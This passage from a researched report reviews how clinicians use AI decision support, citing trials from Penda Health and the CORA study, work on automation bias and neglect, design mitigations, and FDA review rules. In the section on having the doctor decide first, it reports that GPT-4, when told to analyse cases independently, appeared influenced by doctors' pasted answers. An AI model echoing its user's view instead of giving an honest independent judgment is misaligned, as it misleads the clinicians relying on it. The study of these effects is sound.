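The physicians wrote 606 plans, 202 in each condition. The researchers scored them with the same harm-weighted method they had used for the models. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one limited to conventional resources. Some physicians who had access to AI didn't use it, and the gap was larger when plans were compared by whether AI was actually used. That comparison is less reliable, because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill from those who didn't, or may have used it for different kinds of cases.

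Physicians using AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. In transcripts of 222 exchanges with 72 physicians, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan, which helps explain the gap. The physicians averaged only 1.8 messages per case, although those who sent more did not write better plans.

Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either achieved alone. The physicians had evidently thought of useful actions that were missing from the model's plans. A doctor who either copies the model's plan or ignores it would therefore lose useful actions.

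Some of the omissions may reflect what doctors bother to write down, since the automated judge is strict about actions that a plan only implies. The instructions asked for a complete plan, but a busy doctor may still consider some advice too obvious to record. The study is therefore better evidence that AI improved the plans than that the unused suggestions would have helped patients.

Radiologists have shown the same tendency. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy. They gave it too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions in a row may have encouraged participants to give the AI too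 much weight.

### When AI checks the clinician

A clinic can also reverse the roles and have the model check the clinician's decisions for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, did this with a tool called AI Consult. Most care there comes from clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship.

AI Consult runs in the background and leaves every decision to the clinical officer. When the officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open. Red signals a safety problem, and the officer has to read and acknowledge the warning before continuing.

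*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned from the warnings.

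The reviewers judged care from the written record, so some of the improvement could reflect better notes. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

A later trial tested the effect on patients more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

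Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

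In a sample of 2,000 visit records, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. However, prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly change. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool.

One reason for the modest effect is that officers often did not follow good warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5% of these outputs, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The experts judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

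Patients' recovery may also be hard to change. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care conditions clear up without much treatment. Better decisions may therefore make only a small difference to how patients fare.

Having the model review the clinician's decisions has an advantage: if it misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without it, as long as the clinician hasn't become less careful because of it. The model does harm mainly when it persuades a clinician to abandon a sound decision. Experts rated 4.2% of the red-alert outputs as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so this risk is real, but such outputs were much less common than useful warnings.

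### Why errors get past reviewers

Careful checking takes time that clinicians rarely have. In the VeriFact study of hospital summaries, clinicians needed about two and a half minutes to check each statement against the record. At that pace, checking four statements would take about 10 of the 11 minutes that a typical consultation lasted in the Penda trial. Doctors are drawn to AI drafts to save time, but a draft saves time only if they check it faster than they could have written it, which limits how thoroughly they can check.

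Drafts can also create work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. The AI system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists received AI advice while estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and a wrong judgement to a correct one in 29. The 7% rate was the same under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth.

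Rare errors are probably harder to catch, because a reviewer who has read hundreds of sound drafts has little reason to expect a bad one. If 0.5% of notes contain a serious error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day will encounter one about every ten working days. Error rates were far higher in the planted-error trials, at 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. Detection may therefore be worse in practice, although none of these trials varied the error rate to test this.

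Fluent writing also removes a cue that could alert doctors to errors. They might distrust a clumsy note from a colleague, but a language model writes its errors in the same confident style as everything else. *Augmentation or erosion* says this plausibly increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because there is no wrong sentence to spot. Wu and colleagues point out that a trusted but incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. To notice that a plan lacks an urgent blood test, the doctor has to work through the case independently instead of just reading the answer.

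### Designs that may help

#### Showing the source passage

A product can show the passage behind each answer so the doctor can check it quickly. Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, highlighting the relevant sentences and asking physicians whether each passage supported the answer. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician's first answer or only CORA's was right.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
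|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most raters thought at least one passage supported it, compared with 65.8% when none did. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage about the right disease and drug can seem to prove an answer even if it lacks the fact that would settle the question.

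The lower row has only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive passages. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated the passages more generously. An experiment would need to pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing sources to separate these effects.

Other explanations have not reliably protected clinicians either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

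#### Having the doctor decide first

A doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the model's can compare the two. In Xu and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's answer first, including physicians, deferred to it more. But CORA's users all answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after making their own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that doctors achieved with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

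These results are consistent if the best order depends on whether the doctor or the model is more often right. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the doctors on these cases, so deferring to it usually helped. Deciding first offers more protection when the model is likely to be wrong, but doctors rarely know in advance which cases those are.

The order also affects the model. When doctors pasted in their answers along with the case, GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently before comparing its answer with theirs, but the researchers saw signs that the doctors' answers influenced its analysis. A product meant to give an independent second opinion should withhold the doctor's answer until the model has finished.

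#### Flagging doubtful answers

Warnings can direct a doctor's limited time to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI use six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal. The ratings were averages across three models from different families.

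The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a design change can reduce automation bias, but the trial can't show which part of the warning helped. Other models may also detect deliberately inserted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves. A green light on a wrong answer could increase the doctor's trust in it.

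#### Auditing a sample

A hospital can also have experts review a random sample of outputs. This can reveal a common fault that individual doctors have missed, but it won't catch individual errors outside the sample. Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe output in the 99 with enough information to assess.

That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. In the later randomised trial, experts rated 1.1% of red-alert outputs as clearly unsafe and inappropriate. If errors occurred at that rate, an audit of 99 outputs would find none about a third of the time. The trial used a newer version and reviewed only red alerts, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the calculation shows why small audits are better at finding common faults than rare, severe ones. Hospitals could improve their chances of finding the rare ones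 by also sampling cases where the doctor overruled the model or two models disagreed.

### The FDA's reliance on clinical review

In US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline, and it must support a health professional's decisions, not a patient's. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

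The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the last one, it recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data and evidence it uses, and what its limits are. This condition is hard to meet when a decision is urgent, because the clinician may not have time for a review.

The evidence supports part of this approach. Physicians made fewer errors with CORA, which displayed its sources, and were good at resisting its wrong answers when the passages did not seem to support them. But the legal condition requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for the output, not that they do so or catch the errors. Physicians in the CORA study had the passages on screen and had to rate each one, which is more checking than most products require, and they still missed two-thirds of CORA's errors.

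Language models also make it harder to identify the basis of a recommendation. If the answer came from the model's training rather than from the attached source, a doctor who reads that source is not reviewing what produced the answer. Checking the basis of a recommendation also cannot reveal a different recommendation that the model failed to make.

Chanda and colleagues recommend that developers report results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong. Regulators could ask for the same figures and for the share of critical omissions that clinicians notice. They could then check whether clinicians catch a product's errors instead of inferring it from the information on the screen.
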